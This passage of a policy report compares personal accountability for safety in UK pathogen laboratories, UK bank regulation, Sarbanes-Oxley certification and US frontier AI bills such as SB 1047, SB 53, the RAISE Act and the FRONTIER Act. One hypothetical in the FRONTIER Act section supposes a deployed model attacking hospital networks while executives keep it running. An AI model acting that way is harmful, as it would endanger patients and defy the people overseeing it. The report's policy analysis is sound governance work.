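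HSE brought the first prosecution under the 2008 Order, and the institute pleaded guilty to eight breaches, including failures to assess the risks, write proper procedures and keep the regulators informed. The court fined the institute £22,350, a little over half of the £40,000 maximum for eight breaches, and ordered it to pay £50,000 in costs. The court took account of the guilty pleas, the institute's public apology, its charitable status and its limited public funding.

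The Pirbright Institute was prosecuted, but no individual was charged. This avoided a difficult argument over whether the scientists who wanted steady air or the engineers who changed the controls were more to blame. The institute accepted "full responsibility" and said it had reported the breaches as soon as it learned of them. It stopped similar work, and its trustees commissioned an independent review of how it met its licence conditions.

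The conviction meant that a publicly funded research charity paid for a decision made by particular people. The trustees' review may have had consequences for managers, but the conviction did not. The same objection applies to fines on US government laboratories.

### Thermo Electron, 2019

Between April 2016 and February 2018, Thermo Electron Ltd, which had no licence, held a large quantity of infectious avian influenza and West Nile virus at its site in Bishop's Stortford, north of London. According to HSM's *Biological agent breach results in large fine* (2019), concerns arose in September 2017 about a shipment from overseas, and the company kept the material for about five more months.

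The company admitted two offences under the Animal Health Act. The court fined it £40,000 plus £80,000 in costs. An HSE inspector pointed out that the company could have destroyed the viruses, returned them or sent them to a licensed site as soon as it realised it had no licence. Presumably someone at the company decided against these options or failed to make a decision, but the report of the case names no manager.

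The fine was four times the £10,000 maximum for two breaches under the old limit of £5,000 each. Parliament had removed that limit for most such offences in 2015. The fine was still small for a large company. In both prosecutions, the defendant had to pay more in costs than in fines.

A duty to name an official in the licence would not have helped here, because there was no licence. A company that doesn't know it needs a licence won't appoint an official to advise it of that. The ban on unlicensed possession applies to individuals as well as companies, so HSE could at least have considered whether any manager knowingly possessed the viruses.

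### Whether a named official would have helped

The British cases give little support to the idea that naming a responsible person is enough to make a laboratory safer. The institute at Pirbright had an individual licence holder in 2007, but the drain still leaked. No single person or board both knew what Merial was putting into the pipes and could close them or pay for repairs. A US-style Responsible Official at each laboratory might not have solved this, because each official would have covered only one laboratory.

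A named official could have made more difference in 2012 by having the power to refuse the ventilation override. If the institute had required one person's written approval for it, that person could have asked for a risk assessment and checked with HSE. HSE now expects licence holders to assess changes to critical safety controls before making them, but lets them decide who must approve the changes.

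Leaving out the named official has some advantages. Managers cannot easily claim that safety was the adviser's responsibility, because the licence makes the organisation responsible for it. The adviser is also less likely to become a scapegoat. And prosecutors can secure a conviction against the organisation without identifying which employee was at fault, which helped HSE to obtain guilty pleas in both cases.

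The disadvantage is that nobody outside the organisation knows in advance which manager to ask. An HSE official told the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee that inspectors "really have to tease out who is taking responsibility", although senior directors of different organisations were increasingly reaching agreements about it. The committee wanted every site to identify its controlling mind clearly. It found the same problem in government, where no minister had overall responsibility for biosecurity and one minister thought this was satisfactory.

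On balance, the British approach has kept legal responsibility with the institution but has done little to hold the people who run it responsible. US law names an official, yet the organisations are still the ones penalised, so adding a name to British licences would probably not change who gets punished. Adding a clause like section 68 to the 2008 Order would do more, because it would let a prosecutor charge a director who refused to pay for a drain, whether or not the licence named that director.

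## What bank and accounting rules show about personal accountability

British bank regulation and American accounting law put personal duties on senior executives. These duties are closer to those proposed for frontier AI than a laboratory safety officer's are, and researchers and regulators have studied their effects more than those of pathogen rules. There is fair evidence that executives with named responsibilities pay more attention to them and keep better records, but weaker evidence that fewer things go wrong as a result.

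### How the British regime works

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime later spread to insurers and to about 48,000 other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

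Before appointing a chief executive, finance chief or other senior manager, a bank must satisfy itself that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, then obtain the regulators' approval. This test is broader than the security check on a US laboratory's Responsible Official, but regulators seldom refuse anyone outright. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that the regulator received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected an application, though some firms probably withdrew because they expected a rejection.

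Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing their duties. Some duties come with the post, so the finance chief is always responsible for the firm's financial resources. The bank must allocate other duties, such as outsourcing and the protection of whistleblowers, among its senior managers. It must also keep a responsibilities map that shows how all these duties are divided. A similar map at Pirbright might have revealed that nobody was responsible for paying for the drain, although a bank's map covers only the bank.

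Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules. They may delegate work but must do so carefully. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. Parliament first legislated to put the burden of proof on managers, as the due diligence defence does in Canadian and Scottish laboratory law, but later reversed this. The regulator can fine, publicly reprimand or ban a manager who fails in this duty.

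The "certification" part of the title covers less senior staff who could do serious harm. Their employer must check every year that they are fit for the job and issue a certificate, but they do not need the regulators' approval.

### The TSB computer migration

The closest example of an executive punished for a technical failure is at TSB, a British retail bank with 5.2 million customers. TSB moved to a new computer platform on 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. TSB took more than six months to restore normal service to some customers and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

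It was clear who was responsible for the migration. The statement of responsibilities for Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, listed designing and managing it as his duty. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) adds that the bank's risk register named him as owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, its Spanish parent company's computing arm, which built and ran the platform. He had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish business.

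About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready, though some tests were unfinished. The letter also relied on assurances from SABIS's suppliers, and those assurances contained caveats. In a memo recommending that the bank go ahead, Abarca wrote one paragraph saying that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. He did not attach the letter, and the board never received it. He also had not checked whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. Several smaller launches on the new platform had already run into trouble, but Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS afterwards.

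Almost five years after the failure, the PRA fined Abarca £116,600, which it reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. TSB had already paid the two regulators a joint penalty of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England's announcement of his fine. The bank's penalty was about 600 times his reduced fine.

The PRA blamed Abarca for trusting the supplier's word too readily, not for the faults in configuration, capacity and coding that immediately caused the breakdown. In his favour, it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017 and had believed throughout that TSB would not move until it was ready, but good intentions were not enough to count as reasonable steps. The law firm Macfarlanes pointed out that the findings concerned the assurance Abarca himself gave the board, so the case did not settle whether a senior manager could be liable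 for the failings of subordinates.

An accountable executive at a frontier developer could easily end up in a similar position. Suppose the testing team sends her a memo stating that a new model is safe to release, with two tests still running, and she forwards the conclusion to the board. The standard in the TSB case would require her to ask about the two tests and about any problems that earlier models had shown after release, though not to find a dangerous capability herself. Banks have moved computer systems many times, so a regulator has a fair idea of what proper checking looks like there. Methods for testing AI models are much less settled, so the executive and the regulator would have more room to dispute whether her checks were adequate.

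### Few investigations and fewer fines

The Abarca fine was the first for breaching the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers. The law firm Linklaters expected a series of similar cases to follow soon, but the number of cases has stayed small.

By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving at least one senior manager. Most firms had then been in the regime for less than a year, so that figure alone proves little. By June 2023 the FCA had opened 64 investigations, which had led to one enforcement action, according to Consultancy.uk's *FCA failing to apply powers for sanctioning misconduct under SMCR* (2023). City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* later reported 68 investigations since 2017. The FCA had closed 35 of them and issued final notices, which announce a penalty, to two people.

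The PRA also opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its 2020 evaluation, although the cases it had concluded by then mostly concerned older rules. After the Abarca case, it fined Iain Hunter of Wyelands Bank £119,000 for breaches of the limits on large exposures and poor record-keeping. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* notes that the PRA censured the bank rather than fining it because the bank was winding down and short of money. A regulator can therefore penalise an individual when fining the organisation would be pointless, which could also matter for an AI company that had run out of money.

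The fines on Abarca and Hunter total about £200,000, or around £2.50 per role per year when spread over ten years and the roughly 7,850 senior roles that the PRA counted in 2020. This leaves out other penalties, but they would have to be a hundred times as large to raise the figure to £250. As with the Responsible Official, a rational manager would worry more about the investigation, which can last years, and about finding another job afterwards.

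Employers rarely punish their managers either, or at least rarely report it. A firm must notify the regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules, whether by a written warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. The PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers in about four and a half years, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 senior roles. It called the number modest but said it did not know what the right number would be.

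### Attention, paperwork and surveys

Defenders of the regime can accept that fines are rare, because they think the regime works mainly inside firms. Linklaters observed that the FCA relies primarily on firms to make senior managers accountable. One commentator quoted by Global Relay said that directors doze off when told about fines on companies but wake up when told that they could be fined or disqualified themselves.

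The main evidence is the PRA's 2020 evaluation. The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms and individual senior managers, polled its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and reviewed its data. Of those who answered the question, 94% of the 117 senior managers and 96% of the 119 firms thought the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

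In its survey, the PRA asked firms it regulates whether its own rules were any good, and few compliance departments would want to answer no. The PRA acknowledged this problem and advised caution. Respondents were also judging change from memory, with no comparison group outside the regime. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered less than 10% of some 1,500 regulated institutions. That is a smaller problem than the firms' incentive to answer yes, because if 120 firms chosen at random gave a 95% positive answer, the margin of error would be only about four percentage points.

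An earlier FCA review of how banks had adopted the regime has a similar weakness. It relied on interviews that the FCA did not check against documents, according to Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report*.

The Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body that surveyed bank employees every year, is a somewhat more independent source. Junior staff have less reason than their managers to flatter a regulator. In 2016, 58% of employees surveyed agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rising to 66% by 2019. But the mix of people surveyed also changed over those years, and an eight-point rise is much less impressive than 95% approval.

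Bonus cuts can be used to test the new regime's effect without relying on opinion. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut someone's variable pay. The PRA could not show that the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent, because separate rules on bankers' pay already required them.

The strongest evidence that personal accountability affects attention comes from specific changes that an inspector could verify. In its letters to banks, the PRA increasingly asks them to identify the senior manager responsible for fixing each major risk. Some firms reported better handovers between executives and a clearer division of duties on their boards. These changes are more convincing than a general statement that behaviour improved.

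Critics think much of the attention goes into paperwork. In UK Finance's *SMCR*, a summary of the banking trade body's own survey, some respondents complained that the regime had encouraged managers to record decisions and actions instead of looking at culture as a whole. Executives have a motive to write records that protect them, but the records can still be useful. The PRA could show what Abarca had relied on because he had put it in writing. A manager who must write down why a system is ready may also notice that tests are missing.

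Judging by the surveys, the regime has probably made it clearer who is responsible for what, and managers take this seriously. We cannot tell from the surveys whether it prevented bank failures or computer breakdowns. TSB's migration failed even though the bank had a named executive, a detailed statement of his duties and an entry in the risk register.

### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms keep

The government and regulators have since decided that the burden of some parts of the regime outweighs their benefits. In July 2025 they began consulting on how to reduce the regime's overall burden, which they aim to halve. Sam Woods, who heads the PRA, said the first changes would reduce it "without diluting accountability" (FCA, 2025).

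The reform mainly targeted the annual certificates. After receiving 58 responses, the government announced in April 2026 that it would remove the certification rules from statute and leave the regulators to write lighter ones. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that some firms had to carry out thousands of individual assessments a year, and that several respondents saw the certificate as a formality. A small minority argued that the certificate spread a sense of responsibility below the top level.

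Some changes took effect quickly. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, according to the FCA. Previously, it had to obtain the approval within 12 weeks.

On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed the next stage, which would end formal certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) gives the FCA's estimate that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, or 53% of what the regime costs them, which implies a current cost of around £430 million a year. The regulators hope to put the plan into effect in the second half of 2027, but it depends on a bill before Parliament.

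For some senior posts, firms would also be able to notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers warned that this could create openings for "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The FCA accepts that less oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, but says managers in these posts would still be personally accountable.

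The reforms therefore keep the part that most resembles proposals for frontier AI. Senior managers would still have named responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps, and could still be fined. An AI company has a handful of top executives, so applying the same duty to them would cost far less than certifying thousands of employees. But if regulators approve fewer people in advance, they depend more on the threat of punishment afterwards, which they have seldom carried out.

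### Signing the accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley

American accounting law relies on executives certifying their companies' accounts, and some AI bills imitate this with signed compliance statements. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed on a US stock market to sign two statements about its accounts.

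Under Section 302, the two officers certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no significant false or misleading statements, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the internal controls that bring them information, and certify that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, enforces this section through civil cases.

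Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 10 years. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum penalties are $5 million and 20 years.

Section 906 punishes only those who know that the report is defective, so an executive might prefer not to find out. Section 302 makes it harder to stay ignorant, because officers have to certify that they set up and tested a system for finding out. Many chief executives responded by asking the managers below them to sign similar statements. This can alert chief executives to problems, but it can also produce a chain of signatures in which everyone relies on the person below, much as Abarca relied on SABIS and SABIS relied on its suppliers.

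### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, who founded the American hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud that overstated the company's earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him. His lawyers argued that these subordinates had deceived him and were lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on all 36 counts.

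Nobody disputed that the accounts were false or that Scrushy had signed for them. But prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false, and the jury did not believe their witnesses and acquitted him. Prosecutors did convict one of his subordinates, Weston Smith, a former finance chief who confessed and pleaded guilty to false certification.

In a 2009 civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, an Alabama judge still ordered Scrushy to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion. An AI law that relied only on criminal penalties for knowingly false statements would have the same problem as section 906. A civil penalty for failing to check, closer to the British duty to take reasonable steps, would be easier to enforce.

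### Whether certification changed the accounts

Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley have one advantage over the British surveys because researchers could examine share prices and published accounts rather than rely on executives' opinions.

In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their accounts under oath, most of them by 14 August. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the share prices of companies that signed moved no differently from those of companies that did not, which suggests that investors did not think the signatures carried new information. But Beverly Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that the shares of certifying banks rose. One possible explanation for the difference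 is that banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, so a personal guarantee is worth more there. If so, certification might be worth even more for AI models, whose risks outsiders can hardly assess.

Company accounts are more direct evidence of what managers did than share prices, which reflect what investors believed. Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies became more cautious after the Act, making less use of accounting estimates that raise reported profits and recognising losses sooner.

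*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008), distinguishes two ways of making a company's profits look better. Managers can adjust estimates in the accounts, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their debts, or they can change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Adjusting estimates became more common until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002 and then declined sharply, while changing the business became more common after the Act. Changing the business can do more damage to a company, but it is harder for an auditor to challenge and does not make a signed statement false.

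None of these studies of the accounts can isolate the effect of the signature. The same Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and the scandals had made auditors and investors more suspicious. The timing fits the claim that personal duties change how executives behave, but other parts of the Act could explain much of the improvement.

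A narrowly drafted certificate for AI companies could cause a similar shift. If an executive had to certify only that released models had passed certain safety tests, the company might test those models more carefully while taking greater risks with the models it used internally.

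## US bills and laws for frontier AI developers

Two prominent state bills on frontier AI originally required developers to name a responsible person, but neither requirement survived. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's legislature removed the requirement from its RAISE Act three months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version. As of December 2026, the California and New York laws let each developer decide who in the company is responsible for safety, and any fines apply to the company. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, individuals could face prison, but only for defying a government order to suspend or restrict a model.

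### The officer's signature in SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, assess its risks before release and hire an independent auditor. They would also have had to make sure staff followed the protocol, including by "designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The bill did not specify how senior these people had to be or what they would have the authority to stop.

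Two other clauses gave the designation some weight. One required the auditor to assess the company's "designation and empowerment" of the senior personnel, so a company that appointed someone without real authority risked a bad report. The other required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's attorney general, describing how the signing officer had verified compliance and what materials the officer had reviewed. TSB's Carlos Abarca vouched for a supplier largely on the basis of the supplier's own letter, and an AI executive who did the same would have had to disclose it to the state.

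Before August 2024, the bill required the officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which is punishable in California by up to four years in prison. The startup investor Y Combinator argued that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how other people might misuse their software. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied that perjury means knowingly lying and that an honest mistake would not count. He was right about the law, though a founder might still have worried about signing a statement on the risks of a model that nobody fully understood.

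In August, Wiener removed the perjury penalty, leaving the bill with only civil penalties. He said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty would still deter lying to the government. The change probably weakened the bill less than it seemed to. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew the statement was false, and the case against HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy failed on that point. The bill kept the description of the officer's checks, which would have been more useful to an investigator than the threat of perjury.

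Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. His objections would have applied equally to a version without the provisions on senior personnel and the signature.

### California's SB 53 and internal governance

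A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

SB 53's only requirement about responsibility inside the company is that the framework describe how the developer approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation". A company could do this by appointing an executive, setting up a committee or dividing the work among several teams. The law doesn't require it to choose one responsible person, give that person any authority or identify them to the state.

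SB 53 could still make a voluntary appointment enforceable. A large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, so if it promises there to have a safety officer with certain powers, it has to keep that promise. It could remove the promise by revising the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer pays the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

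SB 53 protects safety staff more than the select agent rules protect a Responsible Official. It forbids developers from retaliating against employees who assess, manage or address critical safety incidents for disclosing catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. A head of safety who told the attorney general about a dangerous model would have legal protection, but could not use SB 53 to stop the model's release.

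California's experience may affect what other legislatures try. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad. If the attorney general treated a vague account of internal governance as a breach, companies would have a reason to name a responsible official even without an explicit duty to do so.

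### How New York lost its senior personnel

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 required each large developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". On 27 March 2026 she signed a heavily amended version without that clause.

*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Cooley, compares the two versions of the law. The later version dropped several safeguards, including the designation.

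| Subject | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Safety protocol must designate senior compliance personnel | Framework must describe internal governance; disclosure statement must list points of contact |
| Independent audit | Every year | No duty |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Retaliation | Specific protection for employees, contractors and corporate officers | No specific protection |
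| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The December version was the closest any state came to a workable named-person duty. The senior person could have told colleagues that the law prohibited an unreasonably dangerous release. If management overruled the warning, the senior person could have gone to the attorney general with protection from retaliation, and an outside auditor would have visited every year. The Act gave that person no express power to stop a release, and its penalties applied to the developer. But someone who can cite a clear prohibition and has some job security is in a much better position than most of the laboratory officials described earlier.

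The change came from Governor Hochul. Cooley explains that she signed the original with a memo setting out her concerns, on the condition that legislators agreed to amend the law in 2026. Most of the amendments match California's law, and Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states. Cooley reports no separate objection to naming senior personnel. Legislators most likely dropped the clause when they replaced New York's whole safety protocol with California's framework, which never included it.

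The points of contact are a weak substitute for an accountable executive. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it works on a frontier model in New York, and must renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the points of contact, along with the company's names, addresses and certain owners. Their role resembles the contact role of Canada's licence holder representative, but without the representative's right to use the organisation's powers, so a company could list a junior lawyer.

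New York may still bring back a named executive through regulation. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts a new office of the state's Department of Financial Services in charge, with broad power to make rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to file an annual statement on their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by both their highest-ranking executive and their chief information security officer. A similar statement for AI developers would be familiar to the department, but companies would probably challenge it as going beyond what the legislature intended.

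Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which depends on a named executive.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would bring back audits. They turned one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into this separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

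The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies by size. A large frontier developer is one that, in the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and have an outsider audit their compliance every year.

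Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would have to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for implementation" of the framework, which is almost the same wording as SB 1047's audit clause. But SB 1047 also required the developer to designate these people, while the FRONTIER Act requires only "internal governance practices", as California law does. Having nobody in charge would not in itself break the law, though an auditor could criticise the company for it, and the company would have to publish the criticism in a summary of the audit.

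Large developers would also have to give the government a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact. The primary contact would be "responsible for receiving inquiries", an administrative duty. The public register of developers would omit the contact details. A company that filed false information or operated without a current statement would owe $10,000 a day.

All the signatures the bill requires come from outside the company. The lead auditor signs the annual compliance audit. Very large developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their safety measures are good enough. The organisation's lead partner signs the report to certify that it is accurate, omits nothing material and comes from a qualified evaluator without conflicts of interest. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing how it will correct any problems, but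 none of its executives has to sign this reply. The lead partner then signs an opinion on whether the reply is adequate.

The lead partner, who makes the personal commitment, depends on the developer for information and cannot make it spend money on safety. The developer's chief executive can order that spending but makes no personal statement. The bill also protects verification organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so they take on limited legal risk by signing. Losing the licence would be a more realistic punishment than a lawsuit.

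The bill's rule on false statements follows California's. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or give a false impression in the report it publishes with each new model, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The developer pays a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

### Prison for defying an emergency order

The July bill would punish individuals only for violating an order from the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an impending cyberattack that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anyone who wilfully violates the order, or who "willfully directs, induces, or procures a violation", could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

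Suppose the Secretary orders a developer to stop all internal use of a model that has begun attacking hospital networks. The chief executive tells the head of infrastructure to keep the model running until an important project is finished. The head of infrastructure has read the order but obeys the chief executive. The vice-president for safety finds out and says nothing.

The chief executive directed the violation and would be straightforward to prosecute. The head of infrastructure knowingly carried it out and could face the same sentence, because the FRONTIER Act has no exception for following instructions. The vice-president for safety would probably escape liability, because keeping quiet does not amount to directing, inducing or procuring the violation. Such silence might count as connivance in Britain and as acquiescence in Canada. Under the FRONTIER Act, a named safety executive who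 stays silent could therefore face less legal risk than the head of infrastructure.

A developer that ignores a provisional order would owe up to $10 million a day, or up to $450 million over the 45 days an order can last. The order also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer break it, so the head of infrastructure could in theory owe the daily penalty too.

This offence would be much easier to prove than a false certification. The government serves the developer with an order that identifies the model and states what has to stop, so executives could hardly claim to have misunderstood their duty. The bill also prevents them from disputing the validity of a final order when the government sues to enforce it. They would have to challenge the order separately, in a federal court in Washington.

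But under the FRONTIER Act, executives face prison only after the government has noticed the danger and issued an order. An executive who cut the safety budget, ignored a warning and released a dangerous model before any order would have committed no crime under the bill. The bill relies on fines for the company for most decisions that a safety executive would influence.

The July text also barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The ban would probably have covered a state law requiring a company to publish its safety executive's name. It might not have covered a law that only required the company to appoint one, because internal appointments were not among the banned subjects.

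*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Trahan had since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. A state could therefore go further than Congress and require a named executive.

### The other federal proposals

Two proposals from late 2026 would give the government more control over models before release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.

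The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set mandatory safety standards for models and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills but warn that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the sponsors' outline in November, promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but did not mention a responsible executive.

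Hashim and colleagues don't mention named officers or personal penalties in any of the three bills. Their comparison is short, so this omission is weak evidence about the detailed clauses of MONITOR and SAFE, but it does suggest that the political argument is about who tests models and who can block them. Either bill could easily include a named executive, since a licence application needs a signature and embedded evaluators need someone senior enough to act on what they find.

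Other proposals put liability on companies. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat later proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. Those damages could be far larger than the state fines, but the company would still pay them.

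Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the government powers in the bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. If that is right, a named executive at a company covered by the bill would have less outside support when trying to delay a model.

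Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill also includes prison terms. Such a ban can punish people who were not nominated in advance, just as the British ban on unlicensed animal pathogens applies to individuals as well as institutions. It would be difficult to prove who had decided to build the banned system, but a register of responsible executives would help.

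### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) lists the accord's main commitments as internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety, and stresses that they are voluntary.

In December the White House set deadlines for commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

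These commitments assign safety to teams, auditors and boards rather than to any individual. Boards are a sensible choice because they can overrule a chief executive, which a safety officer normally cannot. But a board decides collectively, and the British rules for senior bankers were meant to stop individuals from using collective decisions as an excuse. The standards for internal controls would be an obvious place to require one executive to lead each safety team and report to the board. Without a law behind the Accord, a company that left the post empty would risk little more than embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

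### The case for personal liability

In an October 2026 Fortune article prompted by the Accord, Giorgos Tsetis made one of the clearest public arguments for punishing individuals. Tsetis, who co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, argued that AI executives can make billions from risky decisions and lose nothing personally if those decisions endanger the public, while fines on their companies are "just another line item". The state penalties support his point about fines.

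He also argued that personal liability makes managers worry about what a safety checklist leaves out, make sure that bad news reaches them early, and be more willing to delay a product. His evidence is his own experience of being legally responsible for a product that people swallowed, and he offers no comparison with supplement companies whose leaders felt less exposed. The British banking surveys suggest a similar effect on executives' attention.

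Tsetis is a surprising advocate because he has invested in the companies concerned. He believes liability would build the public trust that AI companies need. Investors also have a more direct reason to like the idea, since fining an executive instead of the company might spare shareholders' money.

Despite the broader headline, he would penalize only executives who release a system knowing that it poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore the teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. The FRONTIER Act would fine the company for some kinds of concealment, but it would seldom punish an executive for the other failures unless the government had already ordered the company to stop.

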